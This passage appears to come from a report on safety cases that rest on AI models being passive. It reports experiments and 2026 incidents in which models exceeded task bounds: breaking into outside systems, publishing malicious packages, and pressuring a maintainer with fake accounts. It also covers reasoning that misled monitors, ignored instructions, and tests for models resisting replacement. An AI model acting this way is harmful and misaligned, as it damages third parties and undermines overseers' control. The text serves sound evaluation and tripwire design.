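Another experiment comes close to testing this, though it was not designed to. In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) offered models imaginary marshmallows over 15 rounds. Taking them from the start yielded 15 in total and waiting until the end yielded 3, but the user firmly told the model to wait. The prompt described these rewards without telling the model to maximise them. Claude Opus 4.6 still took the marshmallows in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it described the instruction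 as a test or a manipulation. Its successor, Opus 4.7, waited in all 20 runs.

Opus 4.6 seems to have set itself the goal of maximising marshmallows, although it may have been treating any game with payoffs as one to win. Bühler and colleagues also note that the choice was only a word in a reply and had no real effect. Because the two releases differed, an evaluator can't assume that a result for one version of a model holds for the next.

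To test the lower-right condition properly, an evaluator could give an agent its usual tools and a dummy command for delaying its replacement, but no task. The evaluator would tell the agent who may stop it and that a newer model will replace it. Because some agents will use the command by mistake, the evaluator should also measure how often agents break an equally clear instruction unrelated to being stopped. If agents delayed the replacement in 30 of 300 runs and broke the other instruction in 5 of 300, ordinary error would be a poor explanation for the delays.

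The screener can't delay anything, but the company can adapt the paired-patch test for wider permissions. Each pair would contain two harmless patches, one replacing the screener with a newer model and the other replacing some other program. Both descriptions would state that the company had approved the change. If the screener consistently assigned a higher probability of harm to the patch that replaced it, with no technical reason, that would count against the passivity premise.

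## Whether models plan and act without being asked

Most experiments on persistence and shutdown start by giving the model a task. Initiative, or acting without being asked, is more direct evidence of whether a model has goals of its own. News reports about AI systems "acting on their own" often fail to distinguish three kinds of behaviour, which have different consequences for a safety case that depends on passivity. The table gives an example of each for a coding agent asked to speed up a slow web page.

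| Behaviour | Example | Does it contradict passivity? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without a task | Between jobs, the agent starts copying customer records | Yes, unless its prompt suggested it |
| Exceeding the bounds of a task | The agent borrows another team's password because the page loads data from that team's server | Only if it was pursuing something other than the task |
| Planning towards a task | The agent works out 30 steps for making the page faster and follows them | No |

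A long plan is evidence of skill. If someone asked for the result, the plan doesn't show that the model had any other goal. Planning still matters to a safety case, because a model with a goal of its own could pursue it over many steps.

### Agents left without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, observed six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI that had been given no task. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of a cycle the agent wrote a note to itself, and the software immediately started the next cycle with that note and the earlier history. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who gave minimal replies. It had no other way to affect the world.

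All 18 agents found something to do. Seven set themselves projects, four ran experiments on their own thinking, and seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. One agent based on OpenAI's o3 began by recalling what it knew about ant colonies, then invented a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave warnings as well as trails. It worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a test program it could not run, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code.

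The models mostly behaved consistently across runs. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy in all three. Only Grok 4 did something different each time.

Nobody requested the agent's ten-cycle project, but the prompt strongly encouraged it to start one. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it must "proactively choose what to explore". The software also restarted the agent whatever it wrote, so it could not finish. A model that only followed instructions would have produced a project too, so the project is not clear evidence of initiative. The differences between models do reveal propensities, since the same prompt led them to different choices. Szeider attributes the differences to training data and does not claim that the agents were self-aware.

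None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after the session. This is mildly reassuring, though the models date from 2025 and could have done little with more time.

A better test would use three prompts: Szeider's, a neutral one stating only that there is no task at present, and the same neutral prompt with a command for ending the run. If an agent started projects only under Szeider's prompt, the goal came from the prompt. If it started work when it could have ended the run, that would be much stronger evidence against passivity.

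Open-ended instructions can also have effects outside a laboratory. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, indicating that it might have information. The police found the tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The instructions forbade logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic admitted that they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

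Haiku 4.5 chose this task only because someone had told it to choose one, so the case is weak evidence about whether it has goals. But the case shows that a developer who lets a model pick its own tasks can't rely on the premise that models are passive to predict which ones it will pick.

### Plans that nobody suggested

Arghal and colleagues probed a model that moves through a grid and found signs that it plans internally, but only a few steps ahead and towards a goal given in the prompt. Longer plans are easier to see in agents' actions.

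Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, put OpenAI models into simulated cybersecurity exercises that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Each run usually began with a summary of those attempts and some leads to follow, none of which involved attacking outsiders. GPT-6 Astra nevertheless proposed getting harmful code into software written by people unconnected to the exercise, then followed a plan that included deceiving them. It reached the last stage of that plan in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The true rates might be higher, because some runs ended while the model was stuck at an earlier stage.

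The researchers wrote the scenarios to bring out this behaviour and ran the model without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so 29% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra also often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, which may have contributed to the attacks.

A model that is asked for a result and plans the steps itself can still be passive in the narrow sense of having no goals beyond the assigned one. But such planning weakens any safety case that assumes a model won't take harmful steps as long as no one gives it harmful instructions.

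### The incidents of 2026

Similar behaviour has affected real systems. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it, because the outside company that built the exercises had configured them wrongly.

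| Model | What it was trying to do | What it did outside the exercise | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Retrieve hidden text from a fictional company | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Time ran out while it was preparing another |
| Internal research model | Finish an exercise after its target had shut down | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | It recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |
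| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Find a user's name in a fictional company's app | Attacked a real company with almost the same name | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Finish an exercise that it had accidentally made impossible | Broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information | It used up its token budget |

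Mythos 5 decided on its approach within the first 70 actions and published the package after about 1,400. It spent most of the time in between trying to get the accounts it needed. So current models can follow their own plan for more than a thousand actions.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. It later decided it had taken those statements too much at face value. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the same evidence piece by piece, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly acknowledged signs of a real system in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found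 no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Abdullahi's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports that AISI's August report listed 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents. The first figure is a count of runs and the second is a count of actions, and one run can contain several actions. The worst action was the attempted supply-chain attack, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) concluded that the attempt caused no real-world harm but was still serious.

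Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude models submitted sensitive forms when they shouldn't have, got round restrictions on paid data, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to get past a tool's limits. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents. It classed most cases as "persistence", meaning that the model couldn't complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

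Anthropic also built simulations to compare models. In a capture-the-flag exercise that could not be solved within the permitted bounds, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. In ordinary coding tasks that could not be finished inside the sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox's boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The software agent running these simulations tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the comparisons are more informative than the absolute rates.

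Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of the Claude models in these comparisons, yet it overstepped far less than Mythos 5. OpenAI's models came to overstep more over three releases. A developer therefore can't infer a model's propensity to overstep from its capability.

### Too much persistence, or goals of their own?

The models in these incidents may have pursued an assigned task too hard, or they may have had goals of their own that the task happened to serve. Anthropic's assessment favours the first explanation, and its experiments support it in several ways.

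The models often stopped when they could. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and offered the model a way to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone. A model using the exercise as cover for some other goal would have had less reason to quit.

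Clear limits also made a large difference. Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the real company's system in about 69% of replays. A notice on that system forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, nearly all of it read-only, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Souly and colleagues tested a similar limit in the ten scenarios that had provoked GPT-6 Astra most. Adding a sentence that said anything not listed as in scope was out of scope reduced the model's attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

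GPT-6 Astra also requested permission for a specific action in 82% of its runs on those scenarios. The only reply it could get was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as approval in 44% of runs. One might expect an agent with a secret goal to keep quiet about its plans, though it might also request permission in the hope of getting an excuse.

Training is a plausible cause of the biased reasoning. Anthropic had prepared some impossible training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It released a version of Mythos 5 trained without these tasks, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers that decision a mistake. A version trained with a wider set of such tasks showed less biased reasoning.

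Some of the evidence is harder to explain as diligence. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the software maintainer in AISI's incident. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the models had merely been confused, they should also have made some invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. When the researchers replayed the incident with a summary that contained strong evidence of a real victim and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

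The effect of reminders about limits also faded quickly. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the exercise's scope as Mythos 5 was about to act, the model stopped in 90% of replays. With three of the model's own turns between the reminder and the action, it stopped in only 40%. This looks more like the model continuing what it had started than pursuing a hidden aim, but it may still stop following an instruction given at the start of a long job before the job is done.

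The best candidate for a model pursuing a goal of its own is an incident that researchers at China's Alibaba reported in December 2025. One of their agents had opened a connection through the company's firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's security staff were the first to notice. LawZero counts this as a case of implicit agency outside the laboratory. The mining could have been a means of completing an assignment, though it looks unlike any ordinary one. Mythos 5 also looked for cryptocurrency during its incident, to pay for a phone number that would help it finish the exercise. LawZero's account doesn't give the Alibaba agent's task or reasoning, and without those nobody can tell whether it sought money for its own sake or to complete an assigned task.

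In other tests, models have acted against their instructions with no task that would explain it. Anthropic's examples include protecting another model, shaping an evaluation and steering a human colleague. These come from constructed scenarios, as does the test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with an experiment it had objected to. The 2026 incidents happened on real systems, so they avoid the artificiality that Uuk and colleagues found throughout the research literature, but they all began with an assigned task.

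Excessive persistence is the better explanation of the incidents so far, but it still weakens the passivity premise. Although the prompt supplied the task, nobody told the models to put finishing it ahead of other people's property. If a model has that priority in every task, it has a preference that its designers didn't intend, which fits LawZero's definition of implicit agency. A developer could still claim that the model has no aims beyond its assigned task, but not that it has no drive to finish it.

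For the screener, the difference depends on how the company words its job. A screener told only to estimate harm has no further task to complete. But if the company also tells it to keep deployments moving, a drive to complete tasks would give it a reason to underestimate the harm.

### A rate of initiative

A safety case could report how often a model acts without being asked, but that rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's incidents involved seven runs. Six of them turned up in a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's staff found all seven again when they later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds.

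| Runs with a serious or unsanctioned action | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 481 million transcripts of all kinds | about 1.5 in 100 million |
| 6 | 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts with possible internet access | about 4 in 100,000 |
| 9 | 43 AISI runs with internet access | 21% |

The last rate is more than 10 million times the first. The rows cover different models, and AISI's nine runs may include milder actions than Anthropic's seven. But much of the gap exists because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no chance to do anything similar. A developer could therefore lower the rate by adding millions of harmless conversations.

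The denominator should therefore contain only runs in which the model could have taken an unrequested action. The numerator should separate initiative from excessive persistence, since only initiative directly contradicts passivity:

initiative rate = runs with an unrequested action that serves no assigned task / runs with an opportunity for one

overreach rate = runs that exceed the task's bounds in order to complete it / runs with an opportunity to do so

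An evaluator could measure both as follows.

1. Give the agent realistic tools with dummy effects, a clear statement of its limits, and a command for stopping that carries no penalty.
2. Divide the runs between three conditions: no task, a task that is possible within the limits, and a task that is not.
3. If the agent asks for permission to exceed its limits, have the operator refuse. Count these requests separately.
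4. Have reviewers decide whether each unrequested action served the task, once with the model's reasoning and once without.
5. Report the counts, the number of different scenarios and an upper limit for each rate.

Reviewers need to see a model's actions both with and without its reasoning, because the reasoning can mislead them or help them. In the package incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. In the research model's incident, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had mentioned it.

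The table gives invented results for 3,000 runs.

| Condition | Runs with an opportunity | Actions serving no task | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task, neutral prompt | 1,000 | 3 runs | – |
| Task possible within limits | 1,000 | 0 runs | 4 runs |
| Task impossible within limits | 1,000 | 1 run | 210 runs |

The initiative rate is 4 in 3,000, or 0.13%, and the overreach rate is 214 in 2,000, or 10.7%. A developer who combined them would report unrequested actions in 218 of 3,000 runs, or 7.3%, and hide that nearly all of them came from impossible tasks. The passivity premise depends mostly on the other four runs, which people should read in full. Those runs might be mistakes, such as an agent misreading an old note as an instruction.

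Because the sample is small, AISI's 9 runs out of 43 are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Even if an evaluator saw no initiative in 3,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.1%. These limits assume that the runs are independent. The four Opus 4.7 runs came from the same exercise, and the model attacked the same company in each, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Likewise, a thousand runs spread over ten scenarios would be weaker evidence than one run each of a thousand scenarios.

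The screener has no opportunity to take initiative, so the company would have to measure the rate for the same model in a test scaffold and report it alongside the paired-patch test results.

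## Setting tripwires for a case that relies on low agency

The paired-patch tests and the initiative rate measure the screener's behavior only on the day the company runs them. But in its safety case, the company also claims that the screener will stay passive for as long as it is in use. To support that claim, the company has to set tripwires, which are results that would prove the claim wrong, and state in advance how it would respond to each. If a system crosses a tripwire, the company can no longer use passivity as a reason to call it safe, whereas the legal ceilings that Boddy and Joseph propose would ban a system that crossed them.

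### What makes a good tripwire

AI companies already use tripwires for dangerous capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who defended tool AI in 2012, proposed five criteria for choosing them in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024). His tripwires are part of "if-then commitments," under which a developer must have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and will delay the model if those safeguards are missing.

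1. There is a plausible account of how the capability could harm society.
2. Reducing the risk could take difficult safeguards. If a cheap fix would do, the developer should simply apply it now.
3. Without safeguards, the damage could be enormous. Karnofsky looks for a real chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.
4. The description is precise enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so.
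5. The capability might appear fairly soon.

Karnofsky's six suggested tripwires are all capabilities, such as guiding a non-expert through making a biological weapon or automating AI research. Agency clearly meets some of his criteria. A screener with a goal could approve a harmful patch, nobody has an easy way to remove a hidden goal, and models with some agency already exist. Whether the damage would be large enough depends on the deployment. One company's servers are unlikely to be worth $10 billion, but thousands of companies might use the same screener.

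The fourth criterion is harder to meet for agency than for capability. In Karnofsky's example, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. That test is expensive, but a developer can start with cheaper ones, because a model that can't explain the individual steps can't guide anyone through all of them. Tendencies don't build on one another this way. A screener that ignores a chance to gain a minor permission might still take a chance to prevent its own replacement, so restraint in an easy test is weak evidence of restraint in a hard one. The closest equivalent to a limit eval for the screener would be a month of real patches. A screener with a goal would have a strong reason to approve a few of them, and nothing would distinguish those few from the rest.

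### Google's threshold for stealth

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) introduced something close to a tripwire for models that might escape human control. It described two levels of "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. At Level 1, a model understands its situation and can get round basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. For this level, Google suggested using software to monitor the model's written reasoning in high-stakes work inside the company. At Level 2, Google can't rule out the danger even with such monitoring, and it proposed only more research. Google described both levels as illustrative and had no rule for when the risk would be acceptable.

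In April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) turned Level 1 into a working threshold, the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level, with almost the same definition. The new version has no counterpart to Level 2. Tracked levels are for harm that would be significant but not severe, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the response is meant to be proportionate to that lower harm.

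Google runs "early warning evaluations" to find out whether a model is near the threshold. It gives the model suitable scaffolds and extra computing power so that the results also reflect what other people could build with it. Google DeepMind's researchers have built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Once a model reaches the threshold, Google periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including from high-stakes uses inside the company, and adds safeguards such as reasoning monitors if that risk is too high.

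Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each of its more serious "critical" levels, in case a model improves before the next assessment, and requires a safety case at those levels. In the framework, Google commits to neither measure for the stealth level.

One of Google's rules for accepting a model allows a claim much like passivity. A model above the stealth level can still be acceptable if Google judges it "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that significant harm would require. The framework doesn't quantify "very unlikely" or name a test for it. Google therefore has a tripwire for the model's abilities but none for a decision to accept the model because of its propensities.

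### Thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and in Europe

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The threshold depends on reliance and access as well as the model, which fits the view that agency belongs to the whole system. But it concerns what the system could do if something directed it towards sabotage, so a model with no goals of its own could cross it.

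Above the threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely. The argument can start with the limits of a model's abilities. As those limits become harder to show, the argument will probably need other support, including evidence that the model has no propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

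OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 1 model completes complex tasks and deceives people only in narrow situations, under heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts, works by itself for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls most of this exploratory. The tiers again describe ability. For example, a Tier 2 model can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so".

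OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas of capability. A critic complains in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that only one of them, cybersecurity, triggers safeguards against misalignment. In November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards for the industry. Downes (2026), under the same title, quotes its rule that passing "successive capability thresholds" should require proof of sufficient safeguards.

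The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers propensities more explicitly. Under the Code, developers should define risk tiers by capability and may add propensities. The Code lists goal pursuit and power-seeking among the propensities to consider but sets no limit on either. The companies' frameworks also don't limit how often a model may pursue a goal of its own, so a company that relies on passivity has to write its own tripwire.

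### Building a tripwire for the screener

Each premise of the screener's safety case can fail separately, so each needs its own measure. The limits in the table are invented.

| Premise | Measure | The premise fails if |
|---|---|---|
| No patch takes effect without the screener's approval | Weekly attempts to deploy a blocked patch | One attempt succeeds |
| The screener recognises harmful patches | Share of known harmful patches that it blocks | The share falls below 95% |
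| The screener has no goals of its own | Extra approvals for harmful patches that would serve a possible goal | The extra share exceeds 5 percentage points |
| The screener has no tools or memory | Daily comparison of its settings with the approved ones | The settings differ |
| All of this stays true | Date and model version of the last full test | The test is over six months old, or the version has changed |

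Software can check the settings and the version exactly. Checking the premise about goals takes a calculation. If the company tests for a preference for wider permissions, for example, it has to choose a limit and then allow for error and change.

The company first chooses what to measure. It prepares two sets of equally harmful patches, and the patches in one set would also widen the coding agent's permissions. Let d be the screener's approval rate for that set minus its approval rate for the other. If the screener has no preference between the sets, d should be about 0.

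**Step 2: setting the limit.** The company expects the agent to submit 4 harmful patches a year that would widen its permissions, or 20 in five years. The company can tolerate one extra approval in that time, so the limit L is 1 in 20, or 5 percentage points.

**Step 3: subtract the measurement error.** Each set contains n = 2,000 patches. If the true approval rates were 6% and 1%, which puts d exactly at the limit, chance could make the measured difference too low by up to

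e = 1.645 × √[(0.06 × 0.94 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 2,000] ≈ 0.9 points.

The number 1.645 means that chance would cause a larger shortfall only about 5% of the time. The company rounds the error up to 1 point.

**Step 4 is to subtract the expected growth.** The next test is six months away. The company thinks changes in the patches it receives could raise d by up to 2 points before then, so g = 2.

**Step 5: calculate the trigger.**

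T = L − e − g = 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 points.

Suppose the screener approves 66 of the patches that widen permissions and 20 of the others. The rates are 3.3% and 1.0%, so d is 2.3 points and the screener crosses the tripwire. The screener is probably still well below the limit of 5 points, but the company can no longer be confident in the safety case's claim that it will stay below it until the next test.

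OpenAI uses a similar margin for capabilities. It has treated some models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, because it couldn't rule that out.

The error in step 3 covers only chance, not test patches that look different from real ones or a badly matched pair of sets. To estimate the error from those problems, the company could have two teams build the sets separately and compare the results. If one team measured a d of 0.5 points and the other 2.5, an allowance of 1 point would be too small.

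The company also has to repeat the calculation for every outcome on its list, including the screener being replaced and the screener running for longer. A screener that favoured an outcome not on the list would pass.

### What a test without incidents can establish

Some behaviour is serious enough that the company would want to see none at all, such as the same model copying its own files when it runs in a test scaffold. Suppose it does this in a fraction p of runs. The chance of seeing nothing in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

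(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without an incident, the company can state with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1%. The table shows what that would mean if the company used the model 200,000 times a year.

| Test runs without an incident | Upper limit on the rate | Incidents per year at that rate |
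|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.2 |

A developer could run 3,000 tests of most models, but 3 million long agent runs would be very expensive. Clean test results alone therefore can't support the claim that a widely used model will never act on a goal of its own. The safety case also has to show that one such act could do only limited harm.

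Evaluation awareness weakens even the modest claims in the table. If a model recognises a share r of the test runs and behaves well in those, only the remaining runs are informative, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 / [(1 − r)n].

If the model recognises the test in 95% of runs (r = 95%), only 15 of 300 runs count as evidence, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 20%. An evaluator rarely knows r, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The company should therefore report the limit for several values of r, not only for r = 0.

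A tripwire that a single incident can trigger has the opposite problem. Suppose the model has no goals, but a harmless mistake looks like an incident in 0.1% of runs. In 3,000 runs, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The tripwire would go off in almost every test, and people would soon learn to ignore it. The company could instead let reviewers dismiss an incident if it meets criteria for a mistake that were agreed in writing before the test. It could also permit one incident and run more tests. With one incident, the upper limit on the rate is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, so the company would need about 475 runs to claim a rate below 1%.

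### How fast agency grows

The growth allowance of 2 points in the screener's tripwire was a guess. Real figures would have to come from research on how quickly models' tendencies change, but there is little such research. The best-known measure of progress in agents is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that models can complete. It has recently doubled about every four months, though METR's hardest tasks are becoming too easy to measure the best models.

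Time horizons measure ability, but longer runs also give a model more chances to misbehave, even if its tendencies stay the same. Suppose an agent has a 0.01% chance of taking an unrequested action at each step. If run length also doubled every four months, a typical run would grow from 100 steps to 800 in a year, and the chance of at least one such action would rise from about 1% to 7.7%. A company that uses an agent should therefore limit the rate of unrequested actions both per run and per step.

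Nobody has shown that tendencies double as quickly as task lengths. As a stress test, though, the company could ask what would happen to its tripwire if d did. If d grows by a factor k between tests, the trigger has to satisfy k(T + e) = L, which gives

T = L/k − e.

| Time between tests | Growth factor k | Trigger T |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2.5 points |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.5 points |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 0.8 points |
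| 12 months | 8.0 | None possible |

With a year between tests, the allowances for growth and error use up the whole limit. Even a screener measured at exactly 0 might exceed 5 points before the next test. Testing more often helps much more than adding patches. Using four times as many patches would halve the error, but the trigger would still be only about 0.1 points.

Reinforcement learning can change a model's tendencies within a single training run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. This was one run of one model, but it shows why a developer can't test a model halfway through training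 and apply the result to the finished version.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If that is right, a developer could make a model more inclined to seek reward by training it on more varied tasks. A tripwire based on the amount of computing power would miss the change.

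Margins also work badly if agency grows in jumps, and the 2026 incidents research suggests that it does. In Souly and colleagues' exercises, the share of runs reaching the last stage of a supply-chain attack rose from 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 29% for GPT-6 Astra. In Anthropic's simulations, the rate of severely harmful actions fell by more than half between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Changes in ordinary use might be smaller, but a 2-point margin would not cover a 23-point rise from one release to the next.

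The growth allowance is therefore reasonable only while the company keeps the same model. The model's weights don't change, so any drift has to come from its inputs, its instructions or the software around it. A new version needs a new test, however low the previous one scored.

### Changes that should force a new test

Google's rules for retesting depend mainly on capability. After a model's first release, Google repeats its full assessment if a later version has gained significant abilities and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This suits a tripwire on ability, but a developer might retrain a model to be more persistent without making it more skilled. That could invalidate a claim that the model is passive without meeting Google's conditions for a retest.

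A passivity-based safety case needs a longer list.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Any further training | It can create or strengthen a preference | All tests |
| A new tool or permission | A tendency may now have a way to show itself | Initiative tests with the new tool |
| Memory between queries | The model can continue a plan or copy its earlier behaviour | Persistence tests, starting with a full memory |
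| Longer runs | Each run contains more opportunities | Rates per step and per run |
| New standing instructions | The prompt may now supply a goal | Paired-patch tests with the new instructions |
| A new source of patches | The inputs may bring out behaviour that the old ones didn't | Paired-patch tests on samples from that source |

The company should test combinations of these changes as well, because their effects may not simply add up.

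A company that rents its screener from an AI developer may not know when the model has changed, so its contract should require notice of updates. The company can also send the screener the same 500 patches every day and compare the probabilities it returns. If many of the probabilities shift on the same day, the developer has probably changed something, and the old test results no longer apply.

Safety cases are a natural place to record these conditions. When OpenAI accepts the risk from a model, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate them. Google may update a safety case after release, for example when monitoring finds an incident, and sends important changes to its internal reviewers. Such updates should be compulsory when a case relies on passivity.

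Someone also has to watch for the listed conditions. In 2026 one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring samples every token, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing cost.

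### What has to follow a crossing

OpenAI's handling of Astra (released as GPT-6 Astra) shows how one developer responded to a capability tripwire. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning. In September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the threshold and described the stronger safeguards required.

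So Astra stayed in use after it crossed the threshold, but OpenAI could no longer argue that the model lacked a critical cyber capability. It had to argue instead that its safeguards were good enough. A company whose screener crosses a passivity tripwire also has to change its argument, and could proceed as follows.

1. **Stop relying on the screener's approval that day.** Patches from the coding agent wait until a person has reviewed them. The company needs to have reviewers available before it sets the tripwire, or it will be tempted to ignore the result.
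2. **Withdraw the premise in writing.** Everyone who relied on the safety case, such as customers and insurers, should learn that the company no longer claims the screener is passive.
3. **Rebuild the case on another argument.** The company could cut the coding agent's permissions until no patch can do serious harm, or show that the screener can't tell planted patches from real ones.
4. **Investigate the cause.** The company might find a flaw in the test, a misleading phrase in the instructions or a real preference.

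The company might also add a second screener from a different developer. If each screener approved 5% of harmful patches and their errors were independent, both would approve 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them. However, two models that learned from similar text may share preferences and blind spots, so the company would have to measure how often both approve the same harmful patch.

OpenAI has begun to write similar rules for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that a developer have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because it is harder to make rigorous arguments about AI systems than about aircraft or nuclear plants.

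*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's guidelines for safe AI training, describes several rules that would suit a passivity tripwire. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A member of another team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately start its plan for pausing all affected runs. This last rule is almost a tripwire on the safety case, though it applies to training and not to the use of a finished model.

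### Training against the measure

A developer whose model crosses the tripwire will want to fix the model, and the quickest way is to train it on examples like the test. The screener might then lose its preference for wider permissions, or it might only stop showing the preference on patches that look like test patches. Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the danger, because its good results on Anthropic's blackmail test didn't fully carry over to very different situations.

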